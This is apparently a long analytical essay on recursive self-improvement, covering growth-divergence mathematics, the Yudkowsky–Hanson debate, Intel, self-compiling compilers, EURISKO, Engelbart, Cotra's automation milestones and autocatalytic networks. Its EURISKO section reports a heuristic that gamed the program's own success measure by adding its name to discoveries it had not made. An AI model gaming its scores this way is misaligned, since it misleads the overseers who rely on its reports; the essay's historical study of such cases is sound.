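In the equation dy/dt = y^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this comes from choosing a power of y and is not true of all faster-than-exponential growth. He considers a process whose ability A grows at the rate A log A. It eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but it is finite at every point in time. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 at t = 1, about 168 at t = 2, about 1.1 million at t = 3 and about 27 quadrillion at t = 4.

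Ord distinguishes the two kinds of growth by adding up the time needed for each small gain in A, which is shorter when growth is faster. If the total time for all the gains up to infinity is finite, the process diverges in finite time. The total is finite when A grows at a rate of A², but infinite when it grows at a rate of A log A.

He gives a case where A log A might apply. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. But he admits that the range of such cases is narrow, and that a modest amount of duplicated work could take growth outside that range.

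The range becomes much wider once the model allows for the time each round takes. Yudkowsky's equation treats feedback as continuous, so every gain helps immediately. In practice, an AI has to design and train its successor before the successor can do anything. If each round takes a year and adds the square of the current ability, an ability of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after six years, over ten trillion. The continuous equation with the same exponent diverges after one year, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

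Ord proves that a process of this kind diverges only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time and the AI's ability eventually passes every limit. Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that stay too long. If an AI multiplied its ability a millionfold in each round, but no round ever took less than a week, its ability would be finite on every future date. If the rounds instead took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, an AI that gained just one point each time would pass every finite score within 24 months.

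The rounds also have to shorten quickly enough for their total time to be finite. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total still has no limit. If they instead take a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the total is about 1.6 times the length of the first round. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this in 1999 with a model of computers that design faster computers. A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had much the same structure as Yudkowsky's example of researchers running on their own chips. In Solomonoff's model, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and growth becomes infinite after four years in total.

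Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds indefinitely. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites its own instructions and tools, but the gains from these should soon run out if nothing else about the AI changes. Loops that bring larger gains involve training a new model or making new equipment, and each takes some minimum amount of time.

A minimum time per generation would greatly change Yudkowsky's chip example. Suppose that three of the 18 months in each generation are factory work that no one can speed up, and faster researchers shorten only the other 15. The generations then take 18 months, 10.5, about 6.8, about 4.9, and so on, approaching three. Ten doublings take about five years, compared with 15 years at the old pace and just under three without the minimum. After that, chips double roughly every three months, which is exponential growth again.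 Ord expects something like this from AI. Progress would be exponential at human speed, then faster than exponential, then exponential at machine speed, and would finally level off.

Short rounds are valuable for the same reason frequent compounding is. Yudkowsky made this point when explaining why he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He wrote that an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year is much worse than one that multiplies itself by 1.001 every hour. Reinvested for a year, the second grows more than 6,000-fold. He therefore expected an AI to improve its software, or move onto existing computers, before waiting for a new chip factory.

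If Ord is right, it will be hard to tell from a loop's early stages whether it will diverge. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. After a year it has risen about 310-fold, and a model built on powers of y would suggest that it will soon become infinite. But if the pattern continues, each month adds a finite amount and the measure never diverges. Divergence depends on how the process behaves at ever higher levels, and observers see only a short stretch of it. An exponent above one over that stretch is some evidence of an explosion, but the rounds may stop getting shorter soon afterwards.

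The choice of measure can mislead observers too. The average time an AI works before making a mistake becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured, even if it still cannot do many things that people can. Ord gives the same warning about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Growth can also be dangerous without diverging or even accelerating. If AI made its own development ten times as fast and left the shape of the curve unchanged, a decade of progress would happen every year.

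## Telling a strong loop from a weak one

A growth curve does not show how strong a loop is, because different causes can produce the same curve. Computing power might have doubled every 18 months because better computers helped engineers design the next ones, or because customers kept paying for more research. Yudkowsky proposed telling such cases apart by changing the output from outside, holding everything else fixed, and seeing how much the later rate of improvement changes.

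*Sustained Strong Recursion* introduces the test with the friend who buys bonds. Suppose he unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he buys one $100 bond a year whatever happens, the windfall never changes his later income. If he invests half of any money he finds at 5%, he earns an extra $250 a year, and more if he reinvests the interest. If he invests only a thousandth of it, he earns an extra 50 cents a year.

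### Intel's engineers and their computers

Tim Tyler had repeatedly argued that Moore's law was already recursive, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered with two questions about the chipmaker Intel. How much would progress slow if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, which were then ten years old? How much would progress speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't extract any knowledge from 2018?

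He expected little change either way. Computing power might double every 19 months, or every 17, instead of every 18. He did not work at Intel and was open to correction, but he guessed that the company spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories, and that computing power was not what held its engineers back.

Computers that double in power every 18 months become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years. Yudkowsky was therefore guessing that a hundredfold change in the engineers' computing power would change the pace of progress by about 6%, or less than 1% per doubling. His imaginary researchers, who run on their own chips, would speed up in proportion to the chips, so six doublings would make them 64 times as fast.

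Even the weak loop would make growth faster than exponential if its small effect continued at every later doubling. In this simple model, chip speeds would still become infinite, but after about 180 years instead of the strong loop's 26 months. The two curves have the same general shape and differ only in how long they take. Hanson asked what separated a "tremendous" effect from a "fractional" one, Yudkowsky's words for the two possible results. He granted that a very simple model might define the difference, but he could not see how to extend that definition to realistic models.

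People who knew more about chips disputed Yudkowsky's guess. One commenter said engineers could not simulate a modern design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers together and that the extra cost would still be small, though he admitted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

A commenter named Jed then said he had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops the methods for manufacturing chips. He thought the relationship between computing power and progress was probably "close to linear". If it were linear, engineers with computers from ten years ahead would need less than a week for a doubling that otherwise takes 18 months.

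Jed gave two examples. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest chains of components allow, and engineers find these chains by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. His second example was a colleague who had worked out how to watch a running chip through an electron microscope, and had written much of the software for it himself. The colleague used this method to trace serious manufacturing faults that no one else could diagnose. Jed added that Intel could not simply replace fast processors with many slow ones, because few people could write software that divided the work well.

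When Yudkowsky asked for a rough estimate, Jed said he was moderately sure that the speed of chip design would scale closely with computing power, so design cycles would run hundreds of times faster on computers from ten years in the future. But manufacturing processes depend on physical experiments, many of which a faster computer would not speed up. Jed had never been a process designer, so he made the cautious assumption that computing power would have no effect on developing those processes.

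Under this assumption, the two men disagree less than their first exchange suggests. Manufacturing determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so if better computers do not improve manufacturing, transistor counts keep doubling every 18 months, as Yudkowsky had more or less guessed. Jed expected better computers to help designers make better use of the transistors. Cheap simulated experiments would let them try much more radical designs, such as chips that did far more work in parallel. These gains would count against Yudkowsky's guess, which was about computing power in general, but Jed did not say how large they would be.

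The answers to the two questions about Intel may also differ greatly in size. Suppose each new generation of chips takes 12 months of factory work followed by six months of simulation. With computers a hundred times as fast, the simulation takes two days, and the generation takes about 12 months instead of 18. With computers a hundred times slower, the simulation takes 50 years. Intel would adapt by designing simpler chips, and Jed expected it to become extremely conservative. But his evidence counts more heavily against Yudkowsky's guess of 19 months than against the guess of 17, because engineers can depend on their computers and still gain little from better ones.

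Jed also explained how a loop can run for decades without its rounds getting shorter. He said design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex, and the extra complexity had used up the extra computing power. Another commenter concluded that access to future chips would produce a small bump that soon levelled off, barring a few large insights.

Yudkowsky told Jed he hadn't known that chip design relied so heavily on simulating physics. Individual processors had stopped getting much faster, and Intel was putting several on each chip instead. Yudkowsky asked whether Jed predicted that Moore's law would slow down, as it should if Intel's design software needed fast single processors. Jed thought Intel could spread its existing simulations over many processors for perhaps the next ten years. Changes that overturned the software's basic assumptions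 would come more slowly, but he could not say when or how much this would matter. Someone else pointed out that if simulation was the bottleneck, progress should now either slow down or speed up, since parallel software was unlikely to improve at exactly the rate needed to keep Moore's law steady.

Nobody produced a revised doubling time, so the size of the effect remained unknown. If it was small, the exponential growth in computing power needed another explanation. Yudkowsky suggested that customers might respond only to improvements of a certain proportion, so Intel spent only what was needed to achieve each one.

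Tyler objected to the test itself. He said Intel's chips have only a small direct effect inside Intel, but they help people all over the world write software, build monitors and publish information online, and Intel's engineers use the results. Giving new computers only to Intel leaves out these indirect effects. Measuring the whole loop would mean giving better computers to the whole economy and waiting for years. Holding everything else fixed therefore means implicitly choosing where the system ends, and a loop that looks weak within one company may be stronger across an industry.

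### A compiler that compiles itself

Programs are easier to test than companies. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, someone can run it on its own source code and get a faster compiler.

Yudkowsky used the example of an optimising compiler that compiles itself to show how a loop can close and then produce no further improvement. The compiled version runs faster but makes the same decisions as the original, because an optimising compiler must not change what a program computes. When it compiles itself again, it therefore produces an identical copy. He compared this one-time gain to buying a single bond.

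He then considered a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every possible optimisation. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster on the first round. It can now try 20% more optimisations in the same time, so if gains are proportional to the work done, the next version is 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total speedup never exceeds 25%. Each round adds a fifth as much as the round before (20 percentage points, then 4, then 0.8), so the multiplication factor, *k*, is 0.2.

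Moving this compiler to a computer that is 10% faster has a modest effect: its own gain levels off at about 28% instead of 25%. On a computer five times as fast, *k* would reach one and the gains would have no limit. No faster computer has ever made a compiler improve without end. Yudkowsky was right to call the proportional assumption unrealistic, because the easiest optimisations usually come first and later ones save less.

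The limit of 25% also depends on each version starting from the original source code. If each version could build on the previous version's improvements, and kept finding as many new ones for the same amount of work, the compiler's speed would rise to 1.2 times the original, then 1.44, then 1.73. This would not last either, because a compiler that must not change what a program computes eventually runs out of ways to make it faster. A loop can therefore die out because each gain is too small to produce many more, or because there is a fixed set of gains to find.

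### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could change its own methods as well as its speed. It worked by heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed AM's ultimate limitation to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat therefore made EURISKO treat heuristics as a subject to investigate, too.

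Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* gives an example of the program revising its own heuristics. One heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded, and EURISKO applied it to another heuristic. The original heuristic was relevant only when several conditions were all met, but the new version needed just one of them. It therefore counted as relevant much more often, but was useful no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one, which it kept permanently, against loosening a heuristic's conditions in this way.

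That is recursion by the definition used here, because the program's output changed how it searched. Yudkowsky called EURISKO more recursive, in an important sense, than humans or natural selection. But he also said it stalled because its improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements.

EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game tournament called Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He added 146 concepts about it to EURISKO by hand, gave the program what looked like a good fleet of 20 large ships, and let it simulate battles between variants. After each battle, EURISKO compared the two fleets and tried to form a rule that explained the result, then used the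 rules to choose the next variants.

By the 1981 tournament, EURISKO had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, while most opponents brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each. EURISKO's fleet won. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the advantages it had found, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Some of what it had learned carried over, including a general rule that the best designs were nearly, but not quite, extreme.

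Lenat had a large part in this. EURISKO spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets, and about every 12 hours he reviewed its work, removing heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that each concept had a label naming its creator. At first every label read "Lenat", but as the battles went on, more and more of them named the heuristic that had produced the concept. The labels show that the program was contributing, but not how many of its contributions would have survived without him.

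The victories may also have depended more on the game than on the loop. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that any program able to simulate large numbers of battles might have found a winning fleet, and proposes trying standard machine-learning methods. Lenat's account partly supports this, because he said fleet design decided most battles and tactics hardly mattered. Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

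On the other hand, Lenat thought the number of legal fleets far too large for a systematic or random search, and the game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about 20 giant ships would be best. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare EURISKO with a version that could change its fleets but not its heuristics. Lenat reported a similar comparison from another task, in which EURISKO simulated the evolution of animals. It made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed quickly once heuristics guided them, and it had found such heuristics easily. This is evidence of a useful loop, but only within one small simulated world.

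EURISKO's results in mathematics were weaker. After about 500 hours, it had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. Lenat had started it with 50 heuristics for mathematics, so eleven more would have been respectable growth if each was as productive as the originals. But he was disappointed to find no powerful new ones specific to the branches of mathematics he had given it. He suspected that people had already made most of the easy discoveries, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

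In his 1983 paper, Lenat attributed most of the difficulty to how EURISKO represented its heuristics. AM had done well because its concepts were short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that a small random change often gives another sensible concept. Heuristics written in Lisp could run to more than a page, and changes to them almost always produced nonsense. He broke them into many small parts, each with a known purpose, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to work again, but EURISKO needed a new kind of part for about every seven heuristics it found. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) similarly concluded from the work that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and what they mean.

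EURISKO had even more trouble with the program that ran its heuristics. Lenat had let EURISKO change this program in order to improve it, but the changes always caused bugs. EURISKO also damaged its own measure of success. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score, and Lenat's team eventually found that it was adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery. They had to put some code where EURISKO could not change it. Anyone who had measured the loop by EURISKO's own scores would have seen a great improvement that had not happened.

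Lenat later attributed this to such programs' lack of ordinary knowledge. In late 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of common-sense knowledge by hand. He expected that once a program had this knowledge, it could learn as people do, from carefully graded reading, questions and metaphors drawn from what it already knew.

Yudkowsky instead thought EURISKO lacked insight. It changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules, so it could not find good changes quickly. Hanson, who found Lenat's theory quite plausible, complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc without saying why the theory was wrong. Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier essays.

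If Lenat's explanation was right, a large stock of facts should have made EURISKO's loop much stronger, but on Yudkowsky's explanation the facts would have helped little without better algorithms for using them. Despite decades of work, Cyc never began to learn in the way Lenat had hoped. This is some evidence that EURISKO lacked more than facts, though it might have needed both facts and better algorithms.

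We may now be able to test some of this directly. Lenat kept the source code private and said in later years that he had no copy. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files turned up in late 2023 in a public archive of old Stanford computer files, where they had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Another programmer has since run EURISKO with almost no changes.

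No published study seems to have used the recovered code to measure how strong the loop was. One experiment would be to give EURISKO a good heuristic at the start and count how many more it finds. During its work on mathematics, EURISKO learned that if it needed to reverse a calculation even once, it was usually worth looking for a fast way to do so. Lenat remarked that the program would have run better with this rule from the beginning, which makes the rule a good candidate for the experiment. Another would be to leave out the morning cull and see how long the program keeps finding anything useful.

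### Engelbart's tools for building tools

EURISKO's loop ran mostly inside one machine, while Engelbart's ran through a team of people. When Hanson asked why Engelbart had not pulled ahead of everyone else, Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse "isn't recursive enough".

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, including some in building computers, but it did not help with much of the work, and a mouse could not design better mice. He concluded that *k* was below one. Engelbart also struggled to capture the value of his ideas because others could copy them. Yudkowsky contrasted the real mouse with an imaginary one that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click.

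Hanson doubted the figure and asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to be generous and had in mind Engelbart's claim that computers would raise people's intelligence. He agreed that computers made people far more productive at some tasks, but said the loop gained only from improvements that people could reinvest in better tools. He thought most office work contributed little to that.

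Both could be right about productivity. Suppose a computer lets an engineer write documents ten times as fast, and writing documents is a tenth of the work of inventing a new tool. The engineer would then invent tools only about 10% faster. To measure the loop, someone would have to observe how quickly the engineer invents tools.

A 10% gain does not by itself put *k* below one. If Engelbart's team had become 10% faster every year by building on the previous year's tools, its speed would have doubled about every seven years. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the further claim that each improvement made the next one smaller or harder to find. He gave reasons to expect this, but no measurements. Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky's mathematical definition did not allow for degrees, so it was unclear how anything could be "not recursive enough".

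Engelbart's history doesn't settle whether his loop was strong or weak. His team didn't dominate the industry, but that may be because the tools barely sped up the invention of new tools, or because they helped everyone else as much as the team. Hypertext and the mouse did spread, and people used them to build later computers, so the loop may have been much stronger for the industry than for Engelbart.

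### Removing the people or the machines

An intervention can also remove something. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, used this idea to define three stages in the automation of an industry. An industry reaches adequacy when its AIs could first make some progress without any people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people, and supremacy when it would produce more without the people.

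The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In Cotra's example, farm output would fall to nothing if nobody could do farm work, and would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. Farming is therefore highly mechanised but has not reached adequacy. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person who joins a chess program can only make its play worse.

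The table shows how an imaginary AI laboratory might pass through the stages. With both people and AIs, it makes 100 units of progress a year.

| Stage | Progress without the people | Progress without the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 10 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy. She guessed that if AI agents had to replace everyone at an AI company, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she would not have been astonished if the milestone had already passed. It is hard to tell, because no company would hand over its research to AIs that could only just do it. The length of the trial also matters, since EURISKO's ability to work through the night without Lenat does not show that it could have worked for a year without him.

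She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She thought the last step would be short because AIs at parity would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands, and would greatly speed up progress. This forecast about the strength of the loop does not follow from the definition of parity, and it could fail if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

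Cotra set separate milestones for producing AI, which includes making chips, running power stations and building the machines needed for both. She expected these to come later. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she said that AI able to sustain itself without people was more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median guess was 50 years. In his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, he had found that work in the physical world always took longer than people expected.

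A laboratory could pass all three of Cotra's milestones with a weak loop. Suppose AIs do all its research and people would only slow them down, but each batch of improvements leads to another only 80% as large. The improvements would eventually dwindle to almost nothing, and bringing people back wouldn't help. The loop could also be strong before the laboratory reached adequacy. If each new AI doubled the speed at which the human researchers built the next one, progress would accelerate sharply, but it would still stop if those researchers left.

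## Whether the distinction depends on how a system is described

Any loop can be described as a chain by giving each event in it a date. The AI a laboratory trains in January helps design the one it trains in April, which helps design the one it trains in July. The July AI cannot change the January one, so no event in this history affects an earlier one. A cascade can also be described as a loop by giving every step the same name. Farming led to writing, and writing helped science develop. If all three are called "technology", the same history becomes one of technology producing more technology.

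If both redescriptions are fair, "recursion" and "cascade" are two ways of describing the same events. Yudkowsky would then have no grounds for treating the historical record as weak evidence about self-improving AI.

### Farming, writing and science

Suppose an AI improves its search method, then its memory, then the way it tests ideas. The list "search, memory, testing" looks like "farming, writing, science" because it leaves out the AI that found each improvement and used it to find the next. Lists of human inventions leave out people in the same way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises Hanson's view of past revolutions with a series in which gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad. This series suggests a cascade, but it sounds like a loop when described more generally, as each technology giving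 people another starting point for inventing more.

Events with different dates can still form a loop, because a loop repeats a kind of thing rather than a particular thing. Each heartbeat, for example, is a separate event, but it is the same kind of event as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a set of economic models, similarly defines a feedback loop as one in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow.

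The labels are harder to settle, because someone has to decide which events are of the same kind. The same work says most technologies arguably have feedback effects, and AI has been in feedback loops for a long time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips powering better chip-design tools. A definition this wide would put a chipmaker in 1985 in the same category as an AI that rewrites its own algorithms.

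Sometimes later events settle whether a process is a cascade or a loop. Science eventually improved farming, when chemists made artificial fertiliser and breeders produced better crops. Larger harvests fed more people, some of whom became scientists. An observer in the year 1000 would have seen a cascade, but by 2000 the process had completed one loop, which took about ten thousand years. The loop still did not change the basic design of the brain, so it was not recursion in Yudkowsky's sense.

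### Why single out minds?

Hanson asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to "our mental architecture" recursive, when many other important innovations also extend the range of things people can deliberately change. Plant breeding, for instance, let farmers change inherited traits in their crops that they had previously had to accept. Each new thing people can change gives them new ways to improve everything else. Hanson added that such innovations might speed up growth, but that the growth rate had changed very rarely.

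A few days later he argued more generally that anyone can describe a new thing as completely new or as another case of something familiar, depending on which features they emphasise, so the question is which abstractions make the most sense. Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too coarse to include the feedback loop is useless for predicting what happens once the loop exists. He compared using one to predicting how a bird will fly outside the atmosphere.

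The comparison suggests that a description is bad if it leaves out something that affects the result and is about to change. "A bird flapping its wings" is equally true at any height, but it does not mention the air. Someone who had only watched birds near the ground would not know how much the air mattered, because it had always been there. Similarly, the brain's design has barely changed in recorded history, so records of economic growth cannot show what changing it would do. This counts against Hanson's use of those records, but it does not help Yudkowsky show that the effect would be large.

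### Hanson's two definitions

Hanson offered two readings of "recursive" in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, and he pointed out that each leaves a question open. If the word means accelerating growth, someone still has to show that a particular process is recursive, even one in which sped-up researchers study how to speed up further. If it means a loop of growth factors, the open question is whether the loop accelerates growth, and Hanson said that some such loops do not.

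Feedback loops and accelerating growth can each occur without the other. A workshop whose tools make more tools might grow by 10% every year, which is a loop with a constant growth rate. Another workshop might buy all its tools with a backer's money and grow by 10% one year, 20% the next and 30% the year after. Its growth accelerates, but its tools don't contribute to the acceleration.

Yudkowsky said he meant neither, and gave his rule for replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). Hanson read this as adding a power to the growth equation. He argued that this either happens or does not, so Engelbart could not have had too little of it. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart lacked a strong, sustained loop.

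When the discussion moved on to Intel, Hanson noticed that Yudkowsky had stopped using the equations. Yudkowsky seemed to have gone back to asking whether growth in X helps Y grow, which helps X grow, as Hanson had originally understood him. Hanson had a point, because the questions about Intel's computers concern the strength of a link, which comes in degrees, and the rule for rewriting the equation has no term for strength. Yudkowsky needed the rule to define a loop and the link's strength to judge whether the loop matters, but he never combined them in one definition.

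### People and machines as one system

Tim Tyler thought Yudkowsky should treat a person with a computer as a single entity, in which neurons do some of the processing and machinery does the rest. He imagined such a person being given an IQ test. She photographs it with her phone, sends it to a firm of test-solvers in India, and gets a very high score within twenty minutes. Anyone who looks only at her neurons will conclude that nothing has improved. Tyler called Intel's chips one organ in a self-improving civilisation, and he thought this self-improvement explained why technology advances steadily.

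One critic replied that cave dwellers had used tools to improve their tools, and asked whether the intelligence explosion began with them. Tyler said it began earlier, with the first animal brains. He also complained that Yudkowsky talked about recursion without saying clearly what was recursing. The complaint was reasonable, but Tyler's own answer covers hundreds of millions of years without singling out any stage.

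Tyler did expect one more dramatic change, when humans drop out of the loop and let it run closer to full speed. To say this, he had to separate the people from the machines again. Suppose the yearly gain in machines is the square root of the product of brains and machines, and both start at one. Over ten years, machines grow 36-fold if brains stay at one, and about 22,000-fold if brains improve in step with them. Someone who recorded only "the man-machine system" while brains stayed fixed could not have predicted the faster growth. Treating people and machines as a single system describes the past fairly, but it leaves out the variable that Tyler and Yudkowsky both expected to change.

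### Comparing two versions of a system

Yudkowsky's best reply was to suggest that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system. For example, one version of a laboratory uses new code written by its AI to train its next AI, while the other stores the code unused. This comparison removes much of the problem with labels. One person may describe the first version as a loop and another as a series of dated events, but both must predict that it will progress faster than the second if the code is any good.

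The reply works less well for a whole civilisation, because it is unclear what the other version would be. In a world where no technology helped with any other, farming could feed everyone except toolmakers. Hanson raised a related problem when another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's rule was meant to make output depend on the time researchers experience instead of clock time. He replied that he was not sure such a definition made sense outside a one-dimensional model.

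A system described with one variable has only one link to remove, the one from the variable to its own growth, but a system described with twenty has up to 400, and the result of the comparison depends on which of them are removed. A reply to Hanson therefore has to work with several variables at once.

### Chains and loops with several variables

In the simplest model, each thing grows at a rate proportional to the amount of whatever helps it. Suppose a chain in which farmland grows by one unit a century, each unit of farmland adds one unit of written records every century, and each unit of records adds one unit of science every century. After *t* centuries there are *t* units of farmland, t²/2 of records and t³/6 of science. Science reaches about 167 units after ten centuries, when it is growing at 30% a century, and 1,333 after twenty, when it is growing at 15%. A longer chain gives a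 higher power of *t*, but the percentage growth rate still falls in any chain with a last step.

As an example of a loop, suppose a factory uses drills only to make lathes and lathes only to make drills. With x lathes and y drills, the yearly increases are x′ = ay and y′ = bx. Differentiating the first equation gives x″ = ay′ = abx, so both numbers eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(ab), even though neither machine makes its own kind. If each drill adds 0.2 lathes a year and each lathe adds 0.05 drills, the rate is √0.01, or 10% a year. A factory with 200 lathes and 100 drills at first gains 20 lathes and 10 drills a year, and both numbers double about every seven years.

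If lathes stop making drills, the factory keeps its 100 drills and gains 20 lathes every year. After a century it has 2,200 lathes, whereas with both links it would have about 4.4 million. The loop's growth rate is the quantity that Hanson thought was missing. If drills were a thousandth as useful, the loop would still exist, but it would grow by only 0.3% a year and take more than two centuries to double. An improver whose loop grew that slowly would be "not recursive enough" in a clear sense.

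A single label can also be harmless in this model. If each lathe counts as one unit of "machinery" and each drill as two, machinery grows by exactly 10% a year, whatever the mix, so machinery does produce machinery. No such weighting works for farmland, records and science, because science adds nothing to any of the three. Calling them all "technology" and predicting steady exponential growth would be wrong.

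An endless cascade is an exception. Suppose science leads to a fourth thing, the fourth to a fifth, and so on without end, each at the same rate as before. The total after *t* centuries, including the one fixed unit that keeps farmland growing, is 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + . . ., which is the series for e^t. A single quantity grows in the same way if each unit of it adds another unit every century. An endless cascade and a self-reproducing "technology" therefore have the same total, about 22,000 after ten centuries.

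One has to look at the parts to tell the endless cascade from the factory. In the cascade, each invention's percentage growth slows, and newer inventions make up nearly all of the total. Farmland, records and science together come to only 227 of the 22,000 units. In the factory, lathes and drills keep growing at 10%. This difference is real, but it doesn't show up in the growth of a whole economy. An economy that keeps inventing new industries may look more like the cascade than the factory.

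### Networks that reproduce together

Chemists studying the origin of life met the same problem when they asked how molecules that cannot copy themselves might multiply as a group. In *Graph Theory and the Evolution of Autocatalytic Networks*, Jain and Krishna draw an arrow from one molecule to another if the first is a catalyst for the second, meaning that it speeds up the second's production. An autocatalytic set is a group in which every member has at least one catalyst inside the group. Any such set must contain a closed path of arrows.

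Their results match the two simple cases. In a chain of three molecules, the first stays constant, the second grows in proportion to time, and the third in proportion to time squared. Two molecules that catalyse each other both grow exponentially, although neither can reproduce alone. For larger networks, they write the arrows as a table of ones and zeros and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which is the rate at which the network eventually grows. This calculation works for any number of variables, so it is an answer to Hanson's worry about models with more than one dimension.

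Suppose molecule B helps A and C, and both help B. The eigenvalue is √2, or about 1.41. If A stops helping B, the eigenvalue falls to one, because the network still has a loop, but a weaker one. Jain and Krishna's arrows are either present or absent, so the rate in their model is zero without a closed path and at least one with it. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's rule was all-or-nothing in the same way. Giving each arrow a strength, as with the lathes and drills, allows rates between zero and one.

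They also show that any network divides into its loops and the remaining items in exactly one way, however the items are numbered. Renaming items therefore cannot create or remove a loop, but merging them can, so the argument about labels is about when to merge items. For example, a chain of three inventions becomes a single thing that helps itself if all three are drawn as one point on the diagram.

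Something can grow as fast as a loop without being part of it. In one of their examples, two molecules catalyse each other and also help a third, which does not help them in return, but its numbers end up growing as fast as theirs. Computer games could likewise improve as quickly as computers without helping anyone design a chip. If the third molecule is replaced by a second pair that works like the first and is fed by it, the ratio of the second pair to the first grows without limit, so the largest part of a growing system need not be the part that drives its growth.

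The length of a loop matters mainly at first. A table in *Emergence and Growth of Complex Networks in Adaptive Systems* gives an eigenvalue of 0 for a chain of four and 1 for loops of both two and three. Hanson had said of his imaginary company UberTool that tools improve each other fastest when the loop is short and the help strong, but in this model a short loop gives only a head start. Suppose each unit of one tool adds 0.1 units of the next every year, and a team starts with one unit of the first tool and none of the others. After ten years it has 54% more of that tool if the loop has two members but only 4% more if it has four, so for a while a long loop looks much like a chain. Both loops later settle at growth of 10% a year.

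### Loops between fields of research

Economists have applied the same idea to research. In a passage Cunningham quotes, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) describe an innovation network, in which discoveries in one research sector raise the rate of discovery in others. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more investment. Growth becomes faster than exponential if all these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

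Each sector might run into diminishing returns alone while the network does not. Suppose, for illustration, that software (S) improves at the rate S^0.6 × H^0.5 per year and hardware (H) at the rate S^0.5 × H^0.6, and both start at one. If hardware never improves, software grows about 56-fold in ten years, and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If both improve, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate equal to its own level to the power 1.1, so both become infinite after ten years. Someone who studied only software could therefore correctly find no explosion there and miss the one that occurs when both improve.

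None of this identifies an optimiser. In *Wrapping Up*, a post of 7 December 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson imagined AIs that improve mostly by gathering more "content", his word for a system's small, separable features. The more content they have, the faster they gather it, while their basic architecture makes little difference. This is mathematically a loop, and it could make the whole AI industry grow very quickly. But if the way the AIs search stays the same, the process is not recursive by the definition used here. From the model we can tell that a return path exists and how strong it is, but we have to look inside the system to see what the path changes.

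### Where the simple model fails

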